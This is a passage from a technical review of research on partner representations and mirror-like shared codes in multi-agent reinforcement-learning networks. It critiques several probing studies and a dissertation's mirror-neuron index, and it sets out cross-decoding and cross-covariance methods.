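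The result fits the calculation of $V$ only in degree, because even the no-influence agent encoded some information. In the no-influence condition, Mon-Williams and colleagues also switched the partner's subtask halfway through, so for a long stretch the agent had evidence about only one of the two speeds. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences in what the agents could observe. Feeding the same recorded observations to all three networks would show how much.

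The probe results have two other limitations. The training and test data came from different episodes but included the same 46 partners, so the results do not show that a probe would work for a partner it had not been fitted to. The researchers also trained five networks for each layout and kept the one with the highest reward. That network may encode more about its partners than a typical one.

A further experiment tested whether the agent could revise what it had encoded. During training, the partner's speeds changed in half of the episodes, at an unpredictable time. In the test, the partner started out fast at ingredients and slow at serving, and these speeds always reversed after 300 of 600 steps. Soup production recovered after the change, and the agent moved its partner from mostly preparing ingredients to mostly serving. In a two-dimensional projection, the agent's hidden states moved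 from the region typical of the old kind of partner to the region typical of the new one. The agent had practised such changes, so we can't tell from this result whether an agent trained with constant partners would also adapt.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which received only their own position, their orientation and the object they were holding. The partner always worked on ingredients and made random moves at a rate that differed between partners. Blind recurrent agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a blind agent without memory. The score of 1.08 is weak evidence about partners, because an agent without memory cannot keep track of the kitchen either. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is better evidence that the agents adjusted to their partners,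 though it comes from scores rather than probes.

The blind agents could not assign work, yet they still benefited from varied partners, plausibly because A should do more of the cooking itself when B is erratic. Thus $V$ can be positive when A is free to change its own work, as well as when A can influence its partner.

### Testing the same agents for matching

These probes detect partner traits rather than matched actions. The blind agents, for example, could adapt to an erratic partner, but they couldn't see its actions and so couldn't match them with their own.

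Testing the sighted agents for matching would not require new training, only new recordings:

| Recording | What it provides |
|---|---|
| A adds an onion, fetches a bowl, ladles soup and delivers it, while B stands still | Codes for A's own actions |
| B does the same four things while A has nothing useful to do | Codes for seen actions, without A's response to them |
| The experimenter overrides A's command, so that B serves when A has told it to prepare ingredients, and the reverse | Separates B's action from A's instruction |
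| A and B each perform every action from several positions | Separates the action from A's location |
| An onion appears in the pot with nobody near it | Separates the action from its effect on the kitchen |

The override is particularly important in this kitchen because A's hidden state probably contains the latest instruction A gave B, and B normally obeys. A probe that appears to read B's action could therefore be reading A's command.

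A's hidden state at step $t$ produces A's action at step $t$, but A sees B's action at step $t$ only in its next observation. The comparison should therefore use A's state just before it acts and its state just after B acts. If a probe can read B's action from A's state before B acts, A is predicting the action, which is a separate finding.

Matching may not be the most likely result. The pair does best when it divides the work, so A will often serve while B fills the pot. If A regularly needs to serve when it sees B fill the pot, then we should expect a counter-matching, by the argument from small weights.

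### Perspective taking and collaborative hunting

Two older studies show how the form of the input and the choice of analysis affect what researchers can conclude about partners. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) adapted an experiment in which a low-ranking chimpanzee could take food that a dominant one did not see. Their agent earned 1,000 points for eating food outside the dominant animal's view and lost 1,000 for eating food within it, so the best action depended on what the other animal could see.

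The agent's view of the world was either self-centred, so that everything shifted when it turned, or map-like, with fixed coordinates. Its movements were relative either to its own body ("forward") or to the compass ("north"). With a self-centred view and body-relative movements, the agent took the food 93% of the time when it was safe and left it 99% of the time when it was not. With a map-like view and compass movements, the figures were 78% and 96%. With a self-centred view and compass movements, the agent took the food only 33% of the time when it was safe.

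Labash and colleagues also trained a network simply to report whether the dominant animal could see the food. With the map-like view, it reached over 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, while with the self-centred view it reached only about 83% after 20. The map-like view therefore made it easier to work out what the dominant animal could see, but not easier to act on that information.

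In three of the four reward-trained agents, a linear decoder could reliably detect from internal activity whether the dominant animal saw the food. Labash and colleagues doubt that the agents reconstructed the dominant animal's view. A rule based on its position, its orientation and the food's location would be enough to determine whether it saw the food. The decoder also detected what the other animal could see rather than what it was doing, so the result has no bearing on action matching.

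In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues trained as many as three predators to catch a prey in an open square. Each predator had its own network, with no memory, and received the positions and velocities of all the agents. When the prey was faster than the predators and every predator was rewarded for a capture, they divided the work, with some chasing while another blocked the escape route. In a two-dimensional plot of their networks' activity, states grouped by how far each predator was from the prey. The grouping was much less clear when only the predator that made the catch was rewarded.

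In an early version of the paper, Tsutsui and colleagues concluded that collaborative hunting does not require predators to model one another. A reviewer objected that a network without an explicit model of other agents may still contain an implicit one, and suggested checking with a linear probe. The researchers did not run the probe but narrowed their claim to the absence of explicit mechanisms comparable to theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want.

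A probe would have answered only part of the question. Probes detect information that varies from one recording to another. If a predator always trains with a partner that blocks on the left, its weights can adapt to that habit even if none of its activity represents it. A successful probe would also have been hard to interpret, because the partner's position and velocity were already in the input. It would need to outperform an identical probe trained on the input alone.

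### Reading a partner's next move

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to driving policies trained by imitation and by reward. Probes predicted which of 64 squares another car would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes on the networks' internal activity outperformed probes on the raw input, but the gain was largest for simple cases such as cars driving straight ahead. In episodes that ended in a collision, the signal for the area near the policy's own car rose clearly only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash.

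Jeon and colleagues then altered the networks' internal representation of another car's future position. The driving plan they decoded from the network changed in 36 of 59 cases for one imitation policy, 40 of 64 for another and 37 of 58 for the reward-trained policy. The networks therefore used information about other cars to form their plans, which gives some causal support for calling this a partner representation. However, the measured effect was on the decoded plan, not on the car's actual driving.

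*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to the kitchen experiments. The researchers trained an Overcooked agent with varied partners in many layouts, and added predicting the kitchen's next state as a second objective. Since that state depends partly on what the partner does, a good prediction has to include the partner's action. By comparing the partner's position in the current state with its position in the predicted one, the researchers recovered its next movement with accuracy well above chance. This also worked for human partners, and worked better for more skilled ones.

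A linear classifier applied to the same network could identify whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. It could not do this when applied to an agent that had trained only with itself. However, the two agents differed in both their training partners and the prediction objective, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network captures a partner's broad skill level, not its detailed intentions.

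An added objective also changes what a positive result means. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a network trained on reward alone may overlook information about teammates that doesn't directly affect the agent's own reward. The paper therefore trains agents to predict their teammates' movements and rewards from the hidden state. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) reports a "social neuron" that encoded whether an expert was present, and attributes it at least partly to an extra "attention loss". Such objectives are useful for obtaining a partner representation, but unsuitable for testing whether reward alone produces one.

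Reward-trained agents can also encode hidden facts about an opponent. In *IRumAI* (2026), a probe on a rummy-playing network identified the opponent's most likely cards with recall 9.9 percentage points higher than card counting. Card counting ignores what the opponent's choices reveal, so the network had probably extracted information from those choices. A probe on the network's raw input would show how much of this information was available without the network's processing.

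These probes target another agent's movements, skill or cards. A matching test also needs a probe for the agent's own actions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides a method, using linear probes to look for an agent's future actions in its recurrent state as it solves box-pushing puzzles. Training such a probe on agent A's upcoming actions and then testing it on agent B's would combine the two lines of work.

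One behavioural result hints that a shared code could be useful. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) asked language models that controlled a robot or a simulated human to predict the other's next action. Their predictions were better when they could observe the other agent's state and when the two had exchanged what they knew about the objects in the room. A suggested explanation is that a model with the same information as its partner can predict the partner's action from what it would do itself. However, the predictions were written answers, so they don't show whether the models used the same internal code for their own actions and their partner's.

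### Setting the conditions

Varied partners give an agent something to distinguish, but they need to vary in the feature that the researcher wants the network to encode. Training with partners that differ in speed encourages the network to encode speed. To encourage it to encode actions, the researcher should use partners that act differently in scenes that look alike, and the agent's best response should depend on which action its partner takes.

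The agent also has to work out the difference for itself. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against players with randomly chosen fixed strategies. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed-strategy players, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up defecting. The evidence is behavioural, but it suggests that labelling the partner can remove the pressure to infer anything from its actions.

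*Influence.* Giving the agent power over its partner's work raised probe accuracy in the kitchen, though the difference between the episodes may account for some of the increase. The agent's speed also matters, because an agent that can do everything alone has little use for information about its partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues made their agent wait two steps between actions because a faster agent settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner, and a slower one had trouble learning the task.

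An agent needs memory to infer a lasting trait such as speed, because the trait shows up only over several steps. But a recurrent network may not use its memory this way. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) rewarded four agents for predicting one another's actions. Recurrent agents that learned together scored 9.97, but agents with neither memory nor observations scored 9.23. The agents had settled on predictable actions. When fixed-policy agents replaced two of the four, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80.

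Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated fixed cycles of actions, starting from a random point in each episode. Now the recurrent agents learned to predict their partners, the memoryless ones did worse, and the blind ones failed. Fixed partners with unpredictable starting points therefore seem a better choice than partners that learn alongside the agent. Even this game gives no particular reason to expect matching, since each agent has separate outputs for its predictions and its own action.

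*Observability.* For a matching experiment, A should be able to see B's actions clearly, but a single observation should not reveal what B will do next. An agent can adapt to a partner it cannot see, but then there are no seen actions to match. Memory can still help when the agent sees the full state, because, as *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the current state does not reveal an opponent's identity or policy. In one of the paper's games, hiding the opponent's state increased the advantage of an agent with recurrent encoders over a memoryless one.

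*Shared or separate weights.* Agents can encode partners that run on different networks, as in Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen. The chaser and explorer agents also developed shared dynamics without sharing parameters. Some systems instead use one policy for every agent. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, each agent sees whether its four nearest neighbours cooperated or defected at the previous step.

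How weight sharing affects partner codes is an open question. Two copies of a network will use the same code when each performs an action, but matching requires one copy to use that code when it sees the other act, and its input may be very different in the two cases. Sharing also tends to reduce diversity, because an agent that trains only with copies of itself never meets a partner with a different policy. A fair test would train one pair of agents with shared weights and another with separate weights, and have both pairs also train with the same set of varied, fixed partners.

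## Scoring single units, with a worked example

The Parma group looked for mirror neurons one cell at a time, and researchers can test the units of an artificial network the same way. They record a unit's activity when something happens to the agent and when the same thing happens to another agent, and score the unit highly if it responds to both. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, tested small networks this way and concluded that the networks had developed mirror-neuron patterns that support a form of empathy. The dissertation includes enough numbers for a reader to recalculate the scores and check what they measure.

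### The game and the networks

Two characters, Frog and Toad, travel along a strip of ground 32 spaces wide. The strip scrolls only if both keep moving, so a stalled character delays the other. Crossing rough ground uses energy, and a character with none left is stuck until it catches a fly or gets help. A hop covers one space and earns a point. A jump can catch a fly, which restores up to four units of energy. A leap covers five spaces and uses one unit. Helping uses one unit and gives the other character two.

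The network receives the whole game state as 100 numbers. The first 32 describe the ground, and the next 32 show where the characters are and what they are doing. Hopping is coded as 4 for Frog and 5 for Toad, but both share the codes for jumping (6), leaping (7), helping (8) and distress (9). Another 32 show the flies, and the last four hold statistics such as energy and score, which Wyrick standardised or set to zero for training.

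Random play produced about six million game states, and a hand-written function labelled each one with roughly the best action for Frog. The networks learned to reproduce these labels. They had one to three hidden layers, usually with 5 to 50 rectified linear units each, and four outputs, one for the probability of each action. Wyrick trained 50 configurations, which differed in size, learning rate and other settings, and saved over 3,500 checkpoints (copies of the networks at different stages of training).

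The test compares four conditions: neither character in distress, only Frog, only Toad, and both. Frog's distress represents the agent's own experience, and Toad's represents something the agent observes.

The dissertation's main example is a network with two hidden layers of 17 units. It chose the labelled action in 92.1% of 100,000 test states. It was right in 96% of the states labelled "help" but only 57% of those labelled "leap", where most of its errors were hops.

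### The score for one unit

Let $\mu_n$ be the average activity of unit $n$ in a given condition. The unit's rise for each character is

$$\Delta_{\text{Frog}} = \mu_n^{\text{Frog}} - \mu_n^{\text{none}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{Toad}} = \mu_n^{\text{Toad}} - \mu_n^{\text{none}}$$

and its score is the smaller of the two:

$$\text{score}_n = \min(\Delta_{\text{Frog}}, \Delta_{\text{Toad}})$$

Taking the smaller rise prevents a unit from earning a high score by responding strongly to only one character. The published averages for the first hidden layer give these results for seven of its 17 units:

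| Unit | Neither in distress | Frog in distress | Toad in distress | Rise for Frog | Rise for Toad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.0483 | 0.0399 | 0.0436 | 0.0352 | 0.0352 |
| 7 | 0.0027 | 0.0543 | 0.0393 | 0.0516 | 0.0366 | 0.0366 |
| 9 | 0.0204 | 0.0128 | 0.0742 | −0.0075 | 0.0539 | −0.0075 |
| 11 | 0.0300 | 0.0345 | 0.0956 | 0.0045 | 0.0656 | 0.0045 |
| 12 | 0.0202 | 0.0630 | 0.0355 | 0.0428 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
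| 13 | 0.0165 | 0.0590 | 0.0330 | 0.0425 | 0.0165 | 0.0165 |
| 15 | 0.0223 | 0.0159 | 0.0129 | −0.0065 | −0.0094 | −0.0094 |

Wyrick identifies units 3, 7, 12 and 13 as mirror neuron candidates. A second table in the dissertation gives lower averages for these units when Frog is in distress, but this doesn't affect their scores, because the rise for Toad is the smaller of the two whichever table is used.

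Unit 9 responds only to Toad and gets a negative score, as it should. Unit 11 gets a positive score even though its rise for Toad is about 15 times its rise for Frog. A score above zero is therefore weak evidence of a shared response.

The score also doesn't account for how much a unit's activity varies within each condition. Dividing the rise for Toad by the typical standard deviation within the two conditions gives about 1.3 for unit 3 and 1.4 for unit 7, but about 0.4 for units 12 and 13. In units 12 and 13, activity when Toad is in distress overlaps heavily with activity when neither character is in distress.

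Unit 15 shows the opposite problem. Its activity falls whichever character is in distress. This is also a shared response, but the score misses it because it counts only rises in activity. *Do monkey F5 mirror neurons show changes in firing rate during repeated observation of natural actions?* found that 22 of 67 macaque mirror neurons also fired less during observation.

Researchers who study monkeys usually test each neuron for a statistically significant increase or decrease in firing in each condition. *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor mirror neurons* counted a neuron as a mirror neuron if its firing changed significantly over the course of at least one of three actions when the monkey performed them, and at least one when the monkey watched them. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, a neuron that doesn't respond to observed actions would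 pass at least one of the three observation tests about 14% of the time, so the researchers used a stricter threshold for each action. As the title indicates, most of the neurons that passed did not use a shared code.

### From unit scores to an index

To compare whole networks, Wyrick averages the scores of all $N$ units and calls the result the Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index:

$$\text{CMNI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\text{score}_n$$

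The index is an average over the four outputs as well as the hidden units, as the published totals show. The checkpoint with the highest listed index has two hidden layers of 11 units, a total score of 0.31917 and an index of 0.01228. Dividing the total by the index gives 26, which is the 22 hidden units plus the four outputs. The same calculation works for all ten checkpoints with published totals.

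This changes what the index means, because an output's score is positive if the network becomes more likely to choose that action no matter which character is in distress. Two unrelated internal codes could produce that behaviour. The outputs may also have a large effect on the index, because they are probabilities between 0 and 1, while the average activities in the table are all below 0.1.

In the 17-unit example, the published index of 0.005372 implies a total of about 0.204 across 38 units. The 17 first-layer scores add up to 0.036, and the three second-layer units with published averages contribute almost nothing. If all these figures come from the same game states, over four-fifths of the total comes from the remaining second-layer units and the outputs. Even if we count negative scores as zero, nearly half of the total still comes from them.

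Dividing by $N$ also makes the index depend on network size. One checkpoint with a single layer of 10 units has a total of 0.157 and an index of 0.0112. The same total in a network with three layers of 10 would give an index of 0.0046. Wyrick reports robust mirror patterns in accurate checkpoints with an index above 0.005, so the same total would exceed that threshold in the small network but not in the larger one. This is a particular problem for a study of whether network size affects mirroring.

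The units' scale is also arbitrary. If we multiply a rectified linear unit's bias and incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network behaves exactly as before, but the unit's score is ten times as high. Dividing each rise by the unit's standard deviation would solve this.

The five low-index checkpoints have totals of only 0.009 to 0.017, too far below the high-index checkpoints for network size alone to explain the gap. But they also perform worse, with validation losses (error on states held out from training) of 0.077 to 0.081, compared with 0.054 to 0.059 for the high-index examples. Four of the five have three hidden layers, while none of the high-index examples do. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether mirroring depends on size, depth or how well the network has learned the task. The index also changes during training. In the run that the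 dissertation plots, it peaks early and then declines.

### The formula for when mirroring emerges

Wyrick proposes that the probability $P$ of mirror patterns emerging follows

$$P \propto f\left(\frac{S}{M}, E\right) \cdot g(D, I)$$

Here $S$ is the complexity of the input, $M$ is the network's capacity and $E$ is its error. $D$ is how much each agent's success depends on the other, and $I$ is how uncertain the agent is about which character it is. The dissertation calls $I$ the "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair principles if they did not know their own place in society.

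The first factor, which Wyrick calls neural economy, resembles the spare-capacity argument for two-layer networks, in which a small network has to reuse its units. Under the second factor, the network will reuse the same units for self and other when the two depend on each other and are hard to tell apart.

The formula does not specify $f$ or $g$, so it makes few predictions that could fail. The published comparisons also do little to test $g$, because in every case Frog and Toad depend on each other in the same way and share the same code for distress. Testing $D$ would require a version of the game in which Frog could advance without Toad.

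### Circuits for leaping and helping

Wyrick next followed the positive weights from the first hidden layer to the outputs and described three circuits. In the first, all four mirror candidates feed second-layer unit 0, whose only positive output weight leads to leaping. Wyrick interprets this as self-preservation. In the second, units 9 and 11, which respond mainly to Toad, feed second-layer unit 7, which leads to helping. In the third, second-layer unit 1 receives input from both groups and also leads to helping. Wyrick describes this circuit as a basis for affective empathy, because the network processes Toad's distress partly through units that also respond to Frog's.

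The published numbers support a simpler description of the third circuit, which looks mostly like a detector of Toad's distress that leads to helping. The average activity of second-layer unit 1 rises from 0.0028 to 0.0096 when Toad is in distress, but only to 0.0033 when Frog is, so its own mirror score is just 0.0005. Multiplying each first-layer unit's rise for Toad by its published weight shows that units 9 and 11 supply about three-quarters of the extra positive input, and the mirror candidates supply the rest.

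The leaping circuit is harder to interpret because the dissertation's description of the game supports two readings of distress. If distress means having no energy, Frog cannot leap, because a leap uses a unit of energy. If it means losing energy on rough ground, leaping away makes sense.

Tracing only the positive weights also leaves out inhibition. When both characters are in distress, the four candidates add about 0.015 to the input of second-layer unit 0. Twelve other first-layer units have negative weights to that unit and, at their average weight, subtract about the same amount. The dissertation attributes the strong connections to Hebbian learning, but these networks learned by gradient descent, which can strengthen a connection for other reasons.

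Borenstein tested the evolved imitators by removing or silencing units. Wyrick did not run such a test, so Wyrick's circuits are hypotheses about what drives leaping and helping.

### One code for two characters

A more basic problem is that the input represents either character in distress as a 9, so a unit can respond to both just by detecting that number.

A unit can score 4 without having learned anything about Frog, Toad or distress. Suppose a unit adds up the 32 numbers showing the characters, subtracts 9, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs 4 + 5 − 9 = 0 when both characters are hopping, 5 when only Frog is in distress, 4 when only Toad is, and 9 when both are. All four mirror candidates are also most active when both characters are in distress, then when only Frog is, then when only Toad is.

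The jump in activity when both characters are in distress is important to Wyrick's argument. Units 3 and 7 reach 21 and 47 times their baseline activity in this condition, which Wyrick attributes to uncertainty about which character is which. The adding unit also responds most strongly in this condition, but only because there are two 9s to add. The multiples are large partly because the baselines are close to zero.

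An untrained network might pass the test too. If a unit's random weights on the character inputs are mostly positive, its activity will tend to rise when either character's code changes to 9. If the characters tend to occupy similar parts of the strip, perhaps half the units could have positive scores before training.

Wyrick notes that when only one character is in distress, the network can identify which one by elimination, because the other still has its own label. But this works only if the other character is hopping, because the codes for jumping, leaping and helping are also shared. In the remaining states, the network would need to identify the characters from the four statistics, if those contain enough information.

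The result also falls outside the definition of action matching, because distress is a state, not an action. Only one network learns, and Toad is a number in its input. Frog's moves in the training data were random, so the network never saw the consequences of its own actions.

The study provides good evidence of a partner representation. Units 9 and 11 respond much more strongly to Toad's distress than to Frog's, and the network usually recognises when to help. The evidence for a shared code is much weaker because the shared input could explain it.

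### Wyrick's replies

In the dissertation, Wyrick anticipates some of these objections, accepting that the network has no agency or identity and does not know that it is modelling a player. Wyrick argues that the network must still separate Frog's state from Toad's to predict the best action, and that it learns to do so during training. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks that mirroring requires self-awareness. However, learning to separate the two states is evidence of distinct codes, so it doesn't help to establish a shared one.

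Wyrick deliberately uses the shared 9 to create uncertainty about identity, which, according to the theory, should encourage shared representations. That may be a sensible way to produce sharing, but it makes the input a poor place to test whether the network would develop sharing by itself.

Wyrick replies that supervised learning required far fewer resources than reinforcement learning and that the game was simple enough to label directly. In the dissertation, Wyrick suggests that similar patterns could plausibly emerge under reinforcement learning, and mentions a successful replication in transformers, the architecture behind large language models, but gives no data for it. Wyrick also acknowledges that the index is untested in other settings.

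### Controls that would repair the test

The first repair is to give each character its own set of on/off inputs for hopping, jumping, leaping, helping and distress. A unit that responded to both characters' distress would then have to combine two separate signals. Changing Toad's distress code from 9 to 10 wouldn't be enough, because a unit that responds to large numbers would still respond to both. As a quicker check, a researcher could keep the numbers but code Toad's distress as 1, so that a detector of large numbers would respond to the two characters' distress in opposite directions.

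With separate inputs, the argument from small weights predicts matching only if Frog needs to respond the same way to its own distress and to Toad's. If distress means having no energy, Frog needs to catch a fly when it is in distress and help Toad when Toad is, so the mirror units might disappear.

Distress is also more likely on rough ground, so the four conditions may differ in terrain as well as in who is in distress. The researcher can avoid this by changing only the character's code in a single game state and measuring how each unit's activity changes.

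Even with these changes, a unit might respond to any striking event. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, tested for this in a brain region involved in pain. They recorded from rats that watched another rat receive electric shocks, felt a painful laser, or heard a tone they had learned to fear. The controls for the two pain conditions were a shock delivered to a grid beside the other rat and a laser aimed close to the recorded rat without touching it. These controls mattered because some cells seemed to respond to the sound of the laser equipment.

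Of 59 cells that responded to the other rat's shock more than to the control, 28 also responded to the observing rat's own pain. About three would do so by chance at a 5% threshold. Of the 28, 25 did not respond significantly to the frightening tone, which suggests that they were not simply responding to anything alarming. Carrillo and colleagues caution that the laser and the tone may still have differed in how arousing or noticeable they were. A similar control for Frog and Toad would add an event that appears as often as distress and changes the input by as much, but has no effect on either character's energy.

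*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why an untrained network is a necessary comparison. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. In a similar example from the paper, linear probes at every layer of BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But when the researchers applied the same method to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the copies.

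For Frog and Toad, a researcher would calculate the index for $B$ networks with the same architecture and random weights, and compare them with the trained network:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.0099. The researcher should standardise the units' activity first, because training can change its scale.

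A different comparison is a network trained in the same way on the same game states, but with shuffled labels, so that it has no useful relationship to learn between distress and action. If its units still get high scores, learning to cooperate did not produce those scores. Shuffled labels also prevent the network from learning to play, so it would help to train another set of networks on the best actions for a version of the game in which Frog can advance alone. Those networks could learn the game without needing to track Toad, which would also test the role of $D$ in Wyrick's formula.

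To test specifically for action matching, the researcher could compare states where the network chooses to leap with states where Toad is leaping and the network chooses something else. Repeating the comparison for jumping would show whether a unit responds differently to leaping and jumping.

Each version needs several networks that differ only in their random seeds. The 50 configurations differ in their settings, so they don't show how much the index varies between networks trained in the same way. The researcher should also use validation loss to choose which checkpoint to test, because the highest index among 3,500 checkpoints will be high partly by luck.

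Finally, researchers need to fix the threshold before calculating any scores. For example, a unit might count as shared only if its standardised change is in the same direction for both characters and larger than 99% of the changes in untrained units. Wyrick reports robust mirror patterns above an index of 0.005 and little or no sign of them below 0.0005, so a checkpoint in the tenfold range between those values could be classified either way.

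## Comparing whole populations and testing cause by removal

Scoring units one at a time can miss a match spread across many units. Suppose agent A has 100 hidden units, and each is slightly more active for lifting the pot than for chopping, by 0.2 standard deviations, both when A acts and when A watches B. With 20 recordings of each action in each condition, a unit has about a 10% chance of passing a test at the 5% threshold in one condition and about a 1% chance of passing in both, so a researcher would expect to find only one "mirror unit". But if the units' noise is independent, adding up all 100 activities multiplies the difference between the actions by 100 and the noise by only 10. The sum then separates lifting from chopping by two standard deviations, enough to classify 84% of the recordings correctly in each condition.

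Single units can also make a match look better than it is. Suppose 10 of the 100 units distinguish lifting from chopping equally well in both conditions, 45 do so only when A acts, and 45 only when A watches. The 10 would pass any test for mirror units. But if all these differences are the same size, the angle $\theta$ between the population's two difference vectors is large:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{d_{do}\cdot d_{see}}{\lVert d_{do}\rVert\,\lVert d_{see}\rVert} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{55}\,\sqrt{55}} \approx 0.18$$

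This makes $\theta$ about 80°, so the codes for doing and seeing are almost unrelated, even though a tenth of the units match.

### Cross-decoding step by step

Cross-decoding compares the two codes directly by training a probe in one condition and testing it in the other. A network with two units illustrates the method. The first column of numbers gives each unit's average activity over the training recordings, and the other columns give its activity in new recordings used for testing.

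| Event | Training average | Test recording 1 | Test recording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts | (3, 2) | (3.2, 1.8) | (2.8, 2.2) |
| A chops | (1, 2) | (1.2, 2.2) | (0.8, 1.8) |
| B lifts | (2, 3) | (2.2, 3.2) | (1.8, 2.8) |
| B chops | (2, 1) | (1.8, 1.2) | (2.2, 0.8) |

1. Train a probe on A's own actions. The averages differ only in unit 1, so the probe learns the rule "lifting if unit 1 is above 2". It classifies all four test recordings of A's actions correctly.
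2. Train a second probe on B's actions. It learns the rule "lifting if unit 2 is above 2", and also gets all four of its own test recordings right.
3. Apply the first probe, unchanged, to the recordings of B. It gets two of the four right, which is what guessing would achieve.
4. Apply the second probe to the recordings of A. It also gets two of the four right.

The network therefore represents both agents' actions, but in unrelated codes.

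Training one probe on both conditions together is not a substitute, because the probe can classify correctly by combining two separate codes. For example, the rule "lifting if the two units add up to more than 4" classifies all eight test recordings correctly, although $d_{do}$ and $d_{see}$ are at right angles.

A careless version of the test can also miss a real match. Suppose watching B adds 3 to unit 1 whatever B does, so the averages are (6, 2) for B lifting and (4, 2) for B chopping. The difference between the actions is the same as when A acts, but unit 1 is always above 2, so the first probe classifies everything B does as lifting. The researcher can prevent this by subtracting each condition's average before training, as long as both conditions contain the actions in equal proportions.

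Accuracy well below chance indicates counter-matching. For example, if B's lifting gave (1, 2) and B's chopping gave (3, 2), the first probe would get every recording of B wrong. To estimate chance accuracy, the researcher can shuffle the action labels many times and repeat the test each time. The raw input and untrained networks are also useful comparisons.

### Own and observed pain in rats

Carrillo and colleagues used cross-decoding on the rats that felt a painful laser and watched another rat receive shocks. They analyzed 69 cells that had ten trials at each of three intensities (high, low and control) in both conditions. Their decoder was a regression that predicted intensity from a weighted sum of spike counts, with a penalty that made it use as few cells as possible.

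A decoder trained on observed shocks also predicted the intensity of the rat's own laser stimulation, with a correlation of 0.66 between the true and decoded values. But a decoder trained on the laser predicted only laser intensity in held-out trials (0.59), not the intensity of observed shocks (0.13, indistinguishable from zero).

The cells that each decoder used explain the asymmetry. The decoder trained on observed shocks used seven cells, which also carried information about the rat's own pain, but the decoder trained on the laser used four, which carried no information about the other rat's pain. The clearest signals of the rat's own pain therefore came from cells that did not also signal the other rat's, even though many cells in the region did. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons Respond to Pain in Self and Others* (Sutherland, 2019), Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, says that 60%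 of the neurons that responded to the rat's own pain also responded to another's. No one would have expected from that percentage that decoding would fail in one direction.

Carrillo and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only the 11 cells that responded significantly in both conditions, and decoding worked in both directions, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.60. This is weaker support for a common code than it seems, because they had chosen the 11 cells for firing more as intensity rose in both conditions. A decoder that learns "more spikes means more intense" in one condition will therefore tend to work in the other. Choosing the cells on half of the trials and testing the decoder on the other half would keep noise in the selection from inflating the result.

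Intensity also varies along a single scale, so a general alarm signal could carry over between conditions. The fear tone makes this less likely for most of the cells, but the decoder never had to distinguish two kinds of event of equal strength. A test of action matching requires distinguishing kinds of event, because lifting and chopping are different actions rather than different intensities of the same one.

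### Dimensions that two networks share

Cross-decoding compares two conditions in one network. The method that Zhang and colleagues applied to pairs of mice, and to their chaser and explorer agents, compares two networks at the same moments. Let $X$ hold the activity of one network, with a row for each unit and a column for each of $T$ time steps, and let $Y$ hold the other's. After standardising every unit to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they calculate the cross-covariance and factorise it:

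$$C = \tfrac{1}{T}XY^{\top} = W_X\,\Delta\,W_Y^{\top}$$

Each entry of $C$ is the correlation between one unit in the first network and one in the second. The factorisation on the right is the singular value decomposition. The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ give the weighted sums of the two networks' units that covary most strongly, and the first diagonal entry of $\Delta$ (the first singular value) is their covariance. Each later pair of columns gives the directions that covary most strongly among those at right angles to all the earlier ones.

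Weak correlations between single units can add up to a strong correlation between weighted sums of those units. If each network has two units, and each unit correlates at 0.4 with both units in the other network, the first singular value is 0.8 and the second is zero. Each weighted sum gives its two units equal weights of about 0.71. If the two units within each network are uncorrelated with each other, the two sums correlate at 0.8.

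Some covariance will appear by chance, especially when activity changes slowly, because two slow signals often drift in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues therefore shifted one network's recording in time by a random lag, moving the part that ran past the end to the beginning, and repeated the analysis. Shifting preserves each network's rhythm and the correlations among its own units but breaks the alignment between the networks. They did this 10,000 times and counted a dimension as shared if both its singular value and its correlation exceeded 97.5% of the values from the shifted recordings. They stopped counting at the first dimension that failed, so if dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 5 passed but 4 failed, the pair had three shared dimensions.

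Passing this threshold shows that the two networks' activity is aligned in time. This can happen without a matching code, as in the earlier example of A clearing the stove when B lifts the pot.

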